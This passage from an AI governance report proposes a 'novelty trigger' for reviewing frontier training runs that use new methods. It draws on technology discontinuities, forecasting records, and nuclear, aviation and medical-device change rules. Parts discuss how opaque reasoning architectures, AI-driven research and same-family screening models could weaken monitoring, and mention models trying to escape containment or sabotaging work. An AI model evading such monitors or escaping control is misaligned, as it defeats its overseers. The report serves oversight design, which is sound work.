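These cases are all famous. To find out how often jumps happen in general, AI Impacts looked at 38 trends in 21 areas of technology, from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials superconduct. In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it last substantially updated in 2020, the size of a jump is the number of years by which progress arrived early:

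size of jump = (new value − value expected from trend) ÷ past progress per year

If a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, the trend predicts 610 today. A new record of 800 would be 190 units above the trend, which equals 95 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts calls a jump large if it equals at least 100 years of progress, and robust if it clearly departs from any plausible reading of the trend.

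AI Impacts found only ten events that passed both tests, including the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the Pyramid of Djoser. About a third of the trends had at least one such jump, and about one in 70 new data points was such a jump. These rates are too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts deliberately chose trends in which it expected to find jumps. Nuño Sempere separately judged in *A prior for technological discontinuities* that 12 of 50 technologies had shown a big jump. If a closer look confirmed only a third of those, the share would be 4 in 50, or 8%.

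Neither of the AI trends in the study had a jump equal to ten or more years of progress. AlexNet was a jump of at most six years. The best chess programs improved from 1984 to 2018 without a ten-year jump, even though that period includes Deep Blue's famous victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997.

This is a low base rate, but ten years of progress is too high a bar for AI policy, because AI methods may become three times as efficient every year. At that rate, a method that brought three years of gains at once would have a compute multiplier of 27, and a run of 4 × 10²³ FLOP using it would match a run at the European threshold with earlier methods. A regulator would certainly want to count such a method, although AI Impacts would not.

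Some of the ten jumps were foreseeable. The first intercontinental missile in 1957 cut the time to send a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. But an unpowered missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, so, as Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress in history*, anyone tracking the speed of rockets could have seen that the record would leap once their range was long enough. Similarly, aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but this made no difference to the record time for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when one could fly 1,600 miles without stopping. In AI, a score on long problems can leap in the same way when a model becomes reliable enough on each step. It is therefore often more useful to track a measure on which the new method is already improving steadily than to track the headline record.

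Many celebrated inventions caused no sudden jump in progress. Penicillin cured syphilis, but AI Impacts found that it didn't put the decline in American deaths from the disease more than ten years ahead of the earlier trend. Breech-loading rifles didn't bring a sudden jump in firing speed over earlier guns.

Before 2012, many AI researchers thought that deep networks first had to be trained on unlabelled images, one layer at a time. AlexNet's designers left that stage out, though they wrote that they still expected it to help. Image researchers soon mostly dropped it. In 2017, Hinton and colleagues introduced capsule networks, which were meant to keep better track of how the parts of an object fit together. The press treated them as a possible successor to the networks that had won ImageNet, but they never replaced those networks. Coconut attracted a lot of attention in 2024, but no company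 is known to use it in a leading model.

Nobody keeps a list of promising new methods that disappointed, so the share that turn out to matter is unknown, though it is probably small. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023 to a single change of architecture, in a period when researchers published thousands of ideas. Most of the failures would never have set off a novelty trigger, because companies abandon weak methods in small trials. Reviews would cover the few methods that survived those trials. These are more likely to have a large effect, but no one has measured how likely.

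### Why the forecasts were wrong

Reviewing new methods would not have helped forecasters if they failed because they didn't foresee how much companies would spend. Spending explains part of the record, including most of the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which used more than 100 times as many parameters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, according to Hadshar, the superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest training run by the end of 2024 was only tens of millions of dollars. Altman has said that GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training during the tournament, cost more than $100 million. Grace also lists massive investment as one reason nuclear weapons were such a jump, since the Manhattan Project cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

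In the other three early cases, most of the improvement came from better methods and data rather than greater spending. AlexNet trained on two gaming GPUs for less than a week, so no compute threshold then or now would have picked it out. The version of AlphaGo that won 494 of 495 games against other programs ran on a single machine, and DeepMind's much larger version beat that one only 77% of the time. Minerva's extra training used about 3% as much compute as PaLM's training.

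Another source of error is the average rate at which methods improve. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, published a well-known forecast of when AI would transform the economy. It assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given performance every two to three years. The later estimate from Ho and colleagues was every eight months. Over four years the difference is large:

halving every 30 months: 2^(48 ÷ 30) ≈ 3-fold gain

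halving every 8 months: 2^(48 ÷ 8) = 64-fold gain

A forecast that uses the wrong rate of algorithmic progress is off by a factor of about 20 after four years, even without a jump. Although this error concerns methods, reviewing individual training runs would be an indirect way to correct it. Regulators could instead measure the rate more often and adjust the threshold.

Forecasters also update slowly. Todd gives two reasons for having been too cautious. The first is that progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster trend would last. Todd often picked a number halfway between the older trend and the faster one, and gave too little weight to a further acceleration, of the kind that OpenAI's pretraining loss has shown since February 2026. The second is that forecasters who think in percentage points underestimate progress that is steady on a logarithmic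 scale. With such progress, going from 10% to 20% on a test takes about as long as going from 2% to 4%, but these forecasters would expect a rise from 10% to only 12% in that time.

The two sets of forecasts for FrontierMath suggest that who is asked, or how they extrapolate, matters a lot. The survey that Epoch AI scored had a median of 40% for the end of 2025. Todd's panel answered in August 2025, with more information, yet most of its members expected less than 32% for the end of 2026. Both groups were looking at the same test and the same family of methods, so the difference must have come from one of those two factors, and a review of the training method would not have removed it.

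A pattern remains in the table after these deductions. The best forecast, for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, extended a method that had already produced one large result. The worst ones, for MATH and the olympiad, were made before the decisive methods had been tried at scale. This is consistent with the idea that the first large run with a method is the hardest to predict, but nine cases are too few to prove anything. The survey of researchers on the Millennium problems also doesn't fit the pattern, since they answered after o1 was out and still missed by 28 years. Developers had better information, as they did with GPT-4's loss, but they have published few predictions of what a new method would enable a model to do.

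A novelty trigger would have caught only some of these jumps. AlexNet, AlphaGo and o1 used something untested at their scale and would have qualified. GPT-3 would not have, and Minerva is doubtful because its extra training used familiar methods on better data and the voting took place after training. Reviewers of o1 might have asked for pilot results that would have given warning of the jump in mathematics. A review would have been less useful for AlexNet, whose whole training run cost less than most pilots do now.

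### Which forecasts people remember

Looking only at famous surprises exaggerates how often forecasters are surprised. A fair test must fix its questions in advance and score all of them, and the results of such tests are less dramatic.

In 2016 AI Impacts' Katja Grace surveyed 352 AI researchers on when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. After ChatGPT appeared, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the answers and concluded that, taken together, they were "just right", although the experts had predicted some milestones too late and others too early. Metaculus analysed all of its AI forecasts and found they clearly beat simple baselines. In one of Steinhardt's four tests, the result was below the forecast.

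When forecasters predict dates, the first questions to be settled tend to be those where the event came earlier than expected. If they expect an event in 2035 and it happens in 2022, the error shows up at once, but if it happens in 2040, nobody can mark them wrong until the late 2030s. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* found that seven of 41 date questions had been settled, six of them earlier than forecast. This bias could produce that result even if the forecasts were accurate. For a fairer check, the analysis also looked at how likely forecasters had thought each question was to be settled by then. They had given four questions a 25–50% chance, and one of the four had happened, which is about what one would expect from accurate forecasts.

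These reassuring results are mostly old, however. Grace's survey and the Metaculus questions predate reasoning models, and in later comparisons AI mostly advanced faster than forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute fixed its questions in 2022, and its AI forecasts, taken together, underestimated the pace of progress. The panel that Todd joined also chose its questions beforehand. In both cases, most misses on AI tests were underestimates, which can't be explained by picking famous cases afterwards. The question writers may still have favoured tests on which they expected fast progress, and a test that models soon solve gets more attention than one they keep failing.

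The selection problem is harder to fix for methods than for test scores, because a forecaster can list next year's benchmarks now but can't list methods that companies haven't disclosed. For a better record, developers would have to write down what they expect a new method to do before each large run that uses it, then publish the result whether or not it is interesting.

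## How a novelty trigger could be written

US regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft and medical devices sort proposed changes by kind and review more closely those that depart from an approved design. Their rules are the best available templates for a novelty trigger. But these rules all start from a design that a regulator has examined, and no AI model has had that kind of examination.

### Rules for changed designs in other industries

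A US nuclear plant operates under a licence and a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents its designers planned for. Under 10 CFR 50.59, a federal regulation titled *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the operator can change the plant without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first, unless the change affects the technical specifications in the licence or meets any of eight criteria.

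Four of the criteria cover known dangers. The operator needs approval for "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency or consequences of an accident already in the report, or of a breakdown of important safety equipment. Two more cover new dangers, such as an accident "of a different type than any previously evaluated". The others cover limits for the barriers that contain radioactive material, and changes to the methods used to show that the plant is safe.

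The criterion about methods would carry over well to AI. Suppose a company has argued that its models are safe because monitors read the models' written reasoning, and it now wants to rely on detectors of internal activity. Under a similar rule, the company would need approval unless the detectors gave essentially the same or more cautious results, or the regulator had already approved them for that use.

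Operators first judge for themselves whether a change needs approval. If they decide it doesn't, they keep a record of why and send the NRC a summary of such changes at least every 24 months. Until the NRC (1999) revised the rule, the need for approval depended on whether a change raised an "unreviewed safety question". NRC (1999) staff proposed dropping that phrase and allowing changes with only minimal increases. NRC (1997) staff had reported concerns with "only a small subset" of the cases operators evaluated in more than 30 years. That is encouraging, though the staff were judging their own agency's rule.

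AI has no equivalent of the safety report. A company can't say how often a planned model would try to escape its enclosure, so it can't say whether a new method would increase that frequency more than minimally. A model trained with a new recipe may also share no parameters with the one before it, whereas a changed plant is mostly the same plant.

Aircraft makers face a test that depends less on numbers. Under *Designation of applicable regulations* (14 CFR 21.101), a maker that changes a certified design normally has to meet the safety rules in force when it applies for approval of the change. It can often use older rules if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds that the change is not "significant". A change is automatically significant if "the general configuration or the principles of construction are not retained", or if the assumptions behind the original certificate no longer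 hold. The FAA sets special conditions for a "novel or unusual design feature" that the current rules don't adequately cover.

Sable would have failed the test about assumptions, because it reasoned differently from the models Galvanic had used to validate its safeguards. A real company could list such assumptions in each safety case and hold a new review whenever a planned run would break one.

The FAA also considers each change together with earlier ones. It adopted this requirement because small approved changes had accumulated into large differences from the original product, according to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013). The nuclear rule is weaker on this point because it compares each change with a safety report already updated for earlier changes, so a series of minimal increases could in principle add up.

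The meaning of "significant" is still disputed 26 years after the FAA published the rule. In July 2026, recommendations to the FAA (2026) called for updating the definition of "significant change" and adding one for "substantial change". They also proposed defining "general configuration" separately from which changes to it are significant. AI regulators would have the same arguments with much less experience. They would also have no equivalent of the airworthiness code, which sets the requirements that a significant change to an aircraft must meet, so an AI company whose run set off the trigger would enter a review with no agreed standard for passing.

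About 98% of the medical devices that need review in the US reach the market by comparison with an older device, according to Shapiro's *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*. If the new device has "different technological characteristics", such as a significant change in materials, design or energy source (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012), the Food and Drug Administration asks whether it is at least as safe and effective as the old one and whether it raises different questions of safety or effectiveness. A technical difference therefore leads to extra questions, and only sometimes to the much slower full approval process.

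Comparing a new device with an older one works because doctors have already used the older one on patients. A leading AI model, however, may be only a few months old when its successor starts training, and the successor may be able to do things the older model couldn't do at all. The FDA can also wait until a device is finished before reviewing it, because a device does little harm before anyone uses it.

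The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out a procedure for medical devices that use AI and change often. The maker submits a plan describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission. An AI company could similarly make routine changes without a new risk review, as long as someone had first agreed which changes were routine.

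### A possible wording

A novelty trigger that borrowed from these rules might read as follows. The numbers are only illustrative.

A developer must finish a review before it starts a training run above the minimum size if, compared with the last recipe it reviewed, the run would:

1. more than double the model's opaque serial depth
2. need less than a third of the compute to reach the same loss, by the most favourable reading of the trial runs
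3. add a reward that depends on the model's written reasoning
4. use an architecture, training algorithm or type of reward at more than 100 times the compute of any earlier run with it
5. break an assumption on which the last safety case relied

The fourth condition is the most straightforward test of novelty, and it gives companies a reason to run good pilots. The company in the invented example, which extrapolated more than 30,000-fold, would need a review. A company that scaled up in tenfold steps would never meet this condition, but it would meet the second if its pilots showed a large gain in efficiency. Because the second condition applies to the whole recipe, it would also cover a large gain from better data.

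Outsiders don't know whether GPT-6 Astra's depth doubled, so the first condition might not have applied to it. The condition about assumptions would have been more likely to apply, provided OpenAI had written down how well it expected monitors to follow the model's reasoning. But that condition is the vaguest of the five, and a company that wanted to avoid reviews could keep its list of assumptions short.

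### Which runs to cover

The minimum size depends on how much a new method could plausibly save:

minimum size = compute threshold ÷ largest plausible compute multiplier

With the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a multiplier of 10 gives a minimum of 10²⁴ FLOP and a multiplier of 100 gives 10²³. Runs of those sizes cost about $700,000 and $70,000, respectively, by Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of chip costs. A minimum of 10²³ would cover many university projects, so 10²⁴ seems a better starting point, with regular revisions as methods improve.

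The aviation rule offers an alternative to a hard cut-off. Makers of small aircraft who change a design can normally follow the rules in the original certificate, but the FAA can demand more if the change is significant in some area. An AI regulator could likewise exempt small runs by default and keep the power to review any of them, though it would still have to find out about those runs.

For reinforcement learning, it would be better to base the trigger on the starting model, because even a short run can matter. The trigger could use the definition in Redwood Research's transparency plan, which covers every general-purpose model within a company that is at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. The definition includes research prototypes, partly because a company can abandon a design more easily at that stage.

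### Who decides, and whether the company has to wait

The nuclear rule lets the operator make the first decision, while the FAA decides for itself whether a change to an aircraft is significant. The nuclear arrangement is more practical for AI, because no regulator could examine hundreds of changes a year at each company. Its weakness is that the person making that first decision works for a company that wants to start training.

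Redwood Research suggests that third parties could verify a company's depth figures by interviewing employees, without having to see the architecture. Employees would also have a way to report false claims to the third party. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US policy group, favors a larger role for government. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that federal examiners check from the outset whether companies follow their safety frameworks and whether the frameworks are adequate. Accredited private firms might later help check compliance, but they would never take over judging adequacy. The plan assumes that no healthy market of such firms exists yet.

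OpenAI's blueprint for federal law would make a strengthened Center for AI Standards and Innovation the government's main body for evaluating frontier models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). The center, or a similar body, could also receive notices about new methods.

Under a notice rule, the company files its assessment and starts training after a short wait unless the regulator objects. Under an approval rule, it can't start until the regulator agrees, just as a device maker can't sell a new device until the FDA clears it. Waiting is expensive if the chips are idle. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, 100,000 chips cost

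100,000 × 24 × $2 = $4.8 million a day

A ten-day wait would therefore cost up to $48 million. In practice the cost could be much lower, because the company settles the architecture well before training starts and could file its notice while still assembling data.

Approval would also be harder to enact. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal analysis, supports approval rules for dangerous AI but predicts that limits on US agency rulemaking will be the largest obstacle. Informal approval already exists for releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in August 2026 that the Trump administration was regularly blocking frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria. With a written test, companies would at least know what to expect.

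The main risk of a notice rule is that an understaffed regulator lets every deadline pass. The regulator could reduce this risk by reading only the notices that met the conditions for depth or efficiency, and by extending the wait for those. Emergency powers would not make up for missed reviews. Under the plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation, the government could halt development at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and a method's novelty alone would not be enough.

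### Secrecy and penalties

A company's newest training methods are among its most valuable secrets. A regulator that collected them from every leading company would be an obvious target for spies, and an official who left to join a competitor would take some of that knowledge with them. The safest filing therefore gives results without describing the methods. It could state that depth will rise by a factor of 2.5 and that the efficiency gain in pilots was between 1.2 and 1.8, while the code and the full change log stay at the company, where inspectors can read them.

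The plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation takes a similar approach to the automation of AI research. Companies would file confidential reports and keep detailed internal records, which examiners could inspect if a report gave them reason to. The law would exempt trade secrets from freedom of information requests. Only disclosures about safety, evaluation and oversight would need public summaries.

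Secrecy has drawbacks for the public too, as the argument over Astra showed. Redwood Research wants companies to publish their policy on opaque architectures, including what evidence they would need to conclude that such a design could still be monitored. It also wants them to give some indication of how much they invest in these designs, such as the rough share of research compute and the number of researchers. These disclosures would give outsiders some warning before a large run without revealing how the design works.

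A company that says nothing about a new method avoids the delay, so the penalty for silence has to outweigh what it saves:

fine > cost of the review ÷ chance of discovery

If a review would cost a company $20 million in delays and the regulator has a 10% chance of discovering that the company skipped it, the fine has to exceed $200 million to deter the company. If protection for whistleblowers raised the chance to 40%, a fine above $50 million would be enough. The largest fines under the EU's AI Act could deter a big company at these odds. The €15 million that a start-up might face would be too small, although a start-up's delay would usually cost less as well.

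Fines work better for missing records than for wrong judgements, since honest engineers will disagree about what is new. Americans for Responsible Innovation would penalise companies that knowingly make false statements or fail to keep the required records, protect those that correct their own errors in good faith, and never penalise a company just for a truthful disclosure. A novelty rule especially needs the last protection, because without it a company that reported a worrying pilot would be worse off than one that ran no pilot.

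### How many false alarms

Suppose a company makes 400 changes to its training recipe in a year, and a competent reviewer who looked closely would alter the plan because of 4 of them. These figures are invented, as are the error rates. A quick screening flags 90% of the important changes and 10% of the others:

important changes flagged: 4 × 0.9 = 3.6

other changes flagged: 396 × 0.1 = 39.6

The company gets about 43 alarms a year, and one in 12 is justified. If a full review takes 30 days of staff time, 43 reviews take about 1,300 days, or six people working full time. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training can afford that. The greater danger is that reviewers will stop looking carefully because they find nothing 11 times out of 12.

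A large run also combines many changes. If it includes 20 harmless ones, each with an independent 10% chance of setting off an alarm, the chance that none does is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The trigger would fire on about 88% of such runs, so it would save the company few reviews. To bring this down to 20%, the false-alarm rate for each change would have to fall to about 1.1%.

A second check would help. It could be a depth calculation and a few small trial runs, taking three days of staff time. Suppose it clears 90% of the remaining false alarms but wrongly clears 10% of the important changes.

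| Step | Important changes examined | Other changes examined | Staff days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening, one hour each | 4 | 396 | 50 |
| Second check, three days each | 3.6 | 39.6 | 130 |
| Full review, 30 days each | 3.2 | 4.0 | 216 |

The company now needs about seven full reviews a year, nearly half of them justified, and the process occupies two people instead of six. But it misses about 0.8 important changes a year, compared with 0.4 if every alarm led to a full review. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how bad a missed change could be, which nobody can estimate well before training.

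The company couldn't easily measure its miss rate. If it reviewed a random 5% of the changes that passed the first screening, it would look at 18 a year and have about a 2% chance of finding an important one. It could learn more by running old changes whose effects it already knows, such as a switch to a new architecture, through the process and counting how many the screeners catch.

### When AI makes the changes

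If AI agents increase the number of changes to 4,000 a year, or about 18 every working day, and the proportions stay the same, the two-step process would need 72 full reviews and 18 people, and would miss nearly eight important changes. Changes can also interact. There are 79,800 possible pairs among 400 changes (400 × 399 ÷ 2) and about 8 million among 4,000, too many for any reviewer to check one by one.

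At a workshop that the research organisation FAR.AI held in Seoul in July 2026, Alan Chan of GovAI explained why automation might weaken oversight. Many checks depend on people who see the work as it happens, notice sabotage or independently object to bad decisions. According to FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), Chan declined to predict that these checks would fail, because outsiders don't know how far automation has gone.

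Companies could also use AI for the screening. It would be fast enough, but the screening model might miss the same problems as the model that proposed the change, especially if both came from the same family. In the experiments on teams of agents, 30 debating copies were worth little more than one independent opinion.

It may be more effective to review the limits within which agents can work. Reviewers would approve ranges in advance, such as a maximum depth and a set of permitted rewards, as with the FDA's change plans. The agents could try anything inside those ranges, and a program would stop any job outside them. The depth calculation is suitable here because it is quick and automatic. A limit on efficiency gains would be harder to enforce automatically because a gain appears only after several trial runs. At fixed intervals, people would compare the whole recipe with the last one they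 had reviewed, so that thousands of permitted changes didn't add up to an unexamined design. The FAA similarly considers earlier changes to an aircraft.

Automation could also trigger a review on its own. Americans for Responsible Innovation would require companies to report quarterly on how much of their research AI carries out, including the share of compute devoted to autonomous work and the share of AI outputs that a person examines. Companies would have four business days to report a material change. They would also have to say whether the volume and speed of output still let supervisors assess each automated action. The group proposed this disclosure in October 2026, and PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (2026) describes it as a way to show officials a potentially accelerating cycle. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how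 they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that a White House task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers at the time.

The four-day report resembles a novelty trigger because a change in how a company works sets it off. But that change is in who does the research, not in what method results, and the company files the report after the change. The August plan also covers only developers that have begun a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year, which would exclude a start-up with an efficient method.

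### Other triggers that go beyond compute

The main discussion of triggers at the Seoul workshop came from Myuhng-Joo Kim of South Korea's AI safety institute. Kim thought compute thresholds tracked risk poorly, because a small specialised model can do real harm, and tools or autonomy can make an ordinary model riskier without making it larger. Kim proposed combining compute with demonstrated capability, autonomy, breadth of deployment, access to tools and the sensitivity of the field in which people use the model. Kim did not include training method. Apart from capability, most of the proposed factors describe how people will use a model, so a company could state its intentions before training.

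Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a more drastic approach in September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with a listed "precursor" trait. It was one of a "plethora" of legislative ideas before the midterm elections, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The magazine Reason objected in November that the ban would criminalise today's AI. This objection is much more serious for a ban than for a trigger, because an overly broad ban takes useful products off the market, while an overly broad trigger makes companies do some unnecessary reviews. A list applied before training, whether for a ban or a trigger, could use only traits that follow from the system's design.

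Others have debated what companies should promise each other. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic proposed making internal use of a model depend on a sabotage test, as described earlier. A company that failed the test could always move forward by improving its monitoring or undoing whatever had made the model harder to follow. *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* suggests beginning with a joint statement or a transparency rule instead of a full ban.

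One commenter asked for a commitment on architecture as well, pointing out that sabotage tests cover only behaviours testers already know to look for, while written reasoning can reveal others. The same commenter suggested that companies publish their monitorability results but not promise a particular score, since a promise would give them a reason to argue about the test. Another doubted that anyone could write binding rules about "neuralese" and enforce them consistently, because the term is too vague. In partial answer, a third said that a gradual decline in how interpretable written reasoning is would be difficult to define, but an architecture whose hidden chain of computation can grow without limit has a precise mathematical definition, so a law could name it.

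Both are probably right. A rule could require a review of every full-bandwidth transformer above the minimum size without much argument about what counts as one. But it would have to rely on tests of trained models, as Hubinger proposed, to detect the gradual loss of monitorability.

The most restrictive proposal would limit the research itself. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes an international regime that bans training above a compute threshold. The regime would also need some restrictions on algorithmic research, because otherwise better methods would keep lowering the compute needed to train a dangerous model, perhaps eventually to a single consumer chip. Inspectors could track researchers and interview them regularly about their work. This might be feasible while fairly few people can advance the field, but researchers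 could move to countries that refuse inspections, and governments might not open their classified programmes to inspectors. If AI did the research, limits on human researchers would achieve far less.

A novelty trigger is much weaker than Barnett's regime because it applies only when someone plans a run. It would not stop a method from spreading, and a company in a country without the rule could use it freely. But the trigger would give regulators early information about how fast methods were improving, which a government would want before considering anything as severe as Barnett's regime.

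### The cost to innovation

Caputo opposes general controls on algorithmic ideas, arguing that regulators would struggle to know which ideas to control and that a duty to register possible breakthroughs would burden researchers for uncertain benefits. Caputo also argues that controls would invite abuse, and that they would not work for long because outsiders can reproduce a method from very little information. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 with its reasoning model R1 within a few months.

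Much of this does not apply to a trigger for large training runs, because researchers could still think of a method, publish it and try it on small models without notifying anyone. The legal obstacles in the US differ too. *Governing AI R&D* expects the largest obstacle to government classification of AI research to be the narrow conditions under which speech can be restrained in advance, whereas the obstacles to approval rules are mainly administrative.

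The rule would still favor old methods over new ones. A company choosing between two designs might keep the familiar one to avoid a review, even if the new one was easier to monitor. Regulators could offer a faster route for changes that pilots showed to be harmless or helpful, but companies would then describe as many changes as possible that way. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) reject the assumption that safer development has to mean slower progress. They recommend avoiding overregulation for now while building the government's ability to regulate well later. Requiring a short notice fits that advice better than requiring approval, and it would give officials practice at reading technical plans before they had the power to block them.

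Any definition of novelty will also go out of date. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, from the Institute for Law & AI, uses the term "governance misspecification problem" for cases where a legal stand-in for risk stops working because of careless drafting or unexpected technology. Compute thresholds are one case, and opaque serial depth could become another if researchers learned to read vectors reliably. An expiry date would force lawmakers to revisit the definition. The federal plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which is a long time for a rule that names particular architectures.

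### Novelty compared with the alternatives

Regulating whole companies would avoid many of these difficulties. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts only five to ten US firms that make frontier systems. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommends targeting developers because the abilities of current systems come from a combination of models, the software around them and compute. A company-based rule could require a review of every major run, whether or not its method was new, but it wouldn't do so automatically. For example, a proposal from Anthropic would require covered companies to confirm that they had implemented their safety framework before they deployed a frontier model, which happens after training.

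The table applies four kinds of trigger to the runs that matter most here.

| Planned run | Compute threshold | Company-based rule | Capability trigger | Novelty trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company, very large run, untried architecture | Covers it, but ignores the method | Covers it | Waits for a model to test | Covers it |
| Start-up, 10²⁴ FLOP, method ten times as efficient | Misses it | Probably misses it | Waits for a model to test | Covers it |
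| Leading company, short reinforcement learning run, new reward | Covers the model, but rarely prompts a review of the run | Covers it | May already apply to the starting model | Covers it if the rule includes rewards |
| Leading company, very large run, familiar method, better data | Covers it | Covers it | Waits for a model to test | Covers it only if the efficiency gain is large |

A capability trigger normally can't apply until there is a model to test, but it can apply before a reinforcement learning run because the starting model already exists.

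Compute and novelty work better together than either does alone. Lawmakers could require a basic review of every run above the existing compute thresholds, so that nobody had to argue about whether a very large run was new. Reviewers of those runs would use novelty to judge which old evidence to distrust. Runs between 10²⁴ FLOP and the thresholds, and reinforcement learning runs on near-frontier models, would need a review only if they were novel. Most false alarms would come from these smaller runs, so the two-step screening would matter most there.

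The start-up is the only case in the table that the other triggers are likely to miss before training. It is also the company a regulator is least likely to have heard of, and it has the fewest staff to handle paperwork. Firms that rent out chips could help by asking any customer planning to use more than 10²⁴ FLOP for training to confirm that it has completed the screening.
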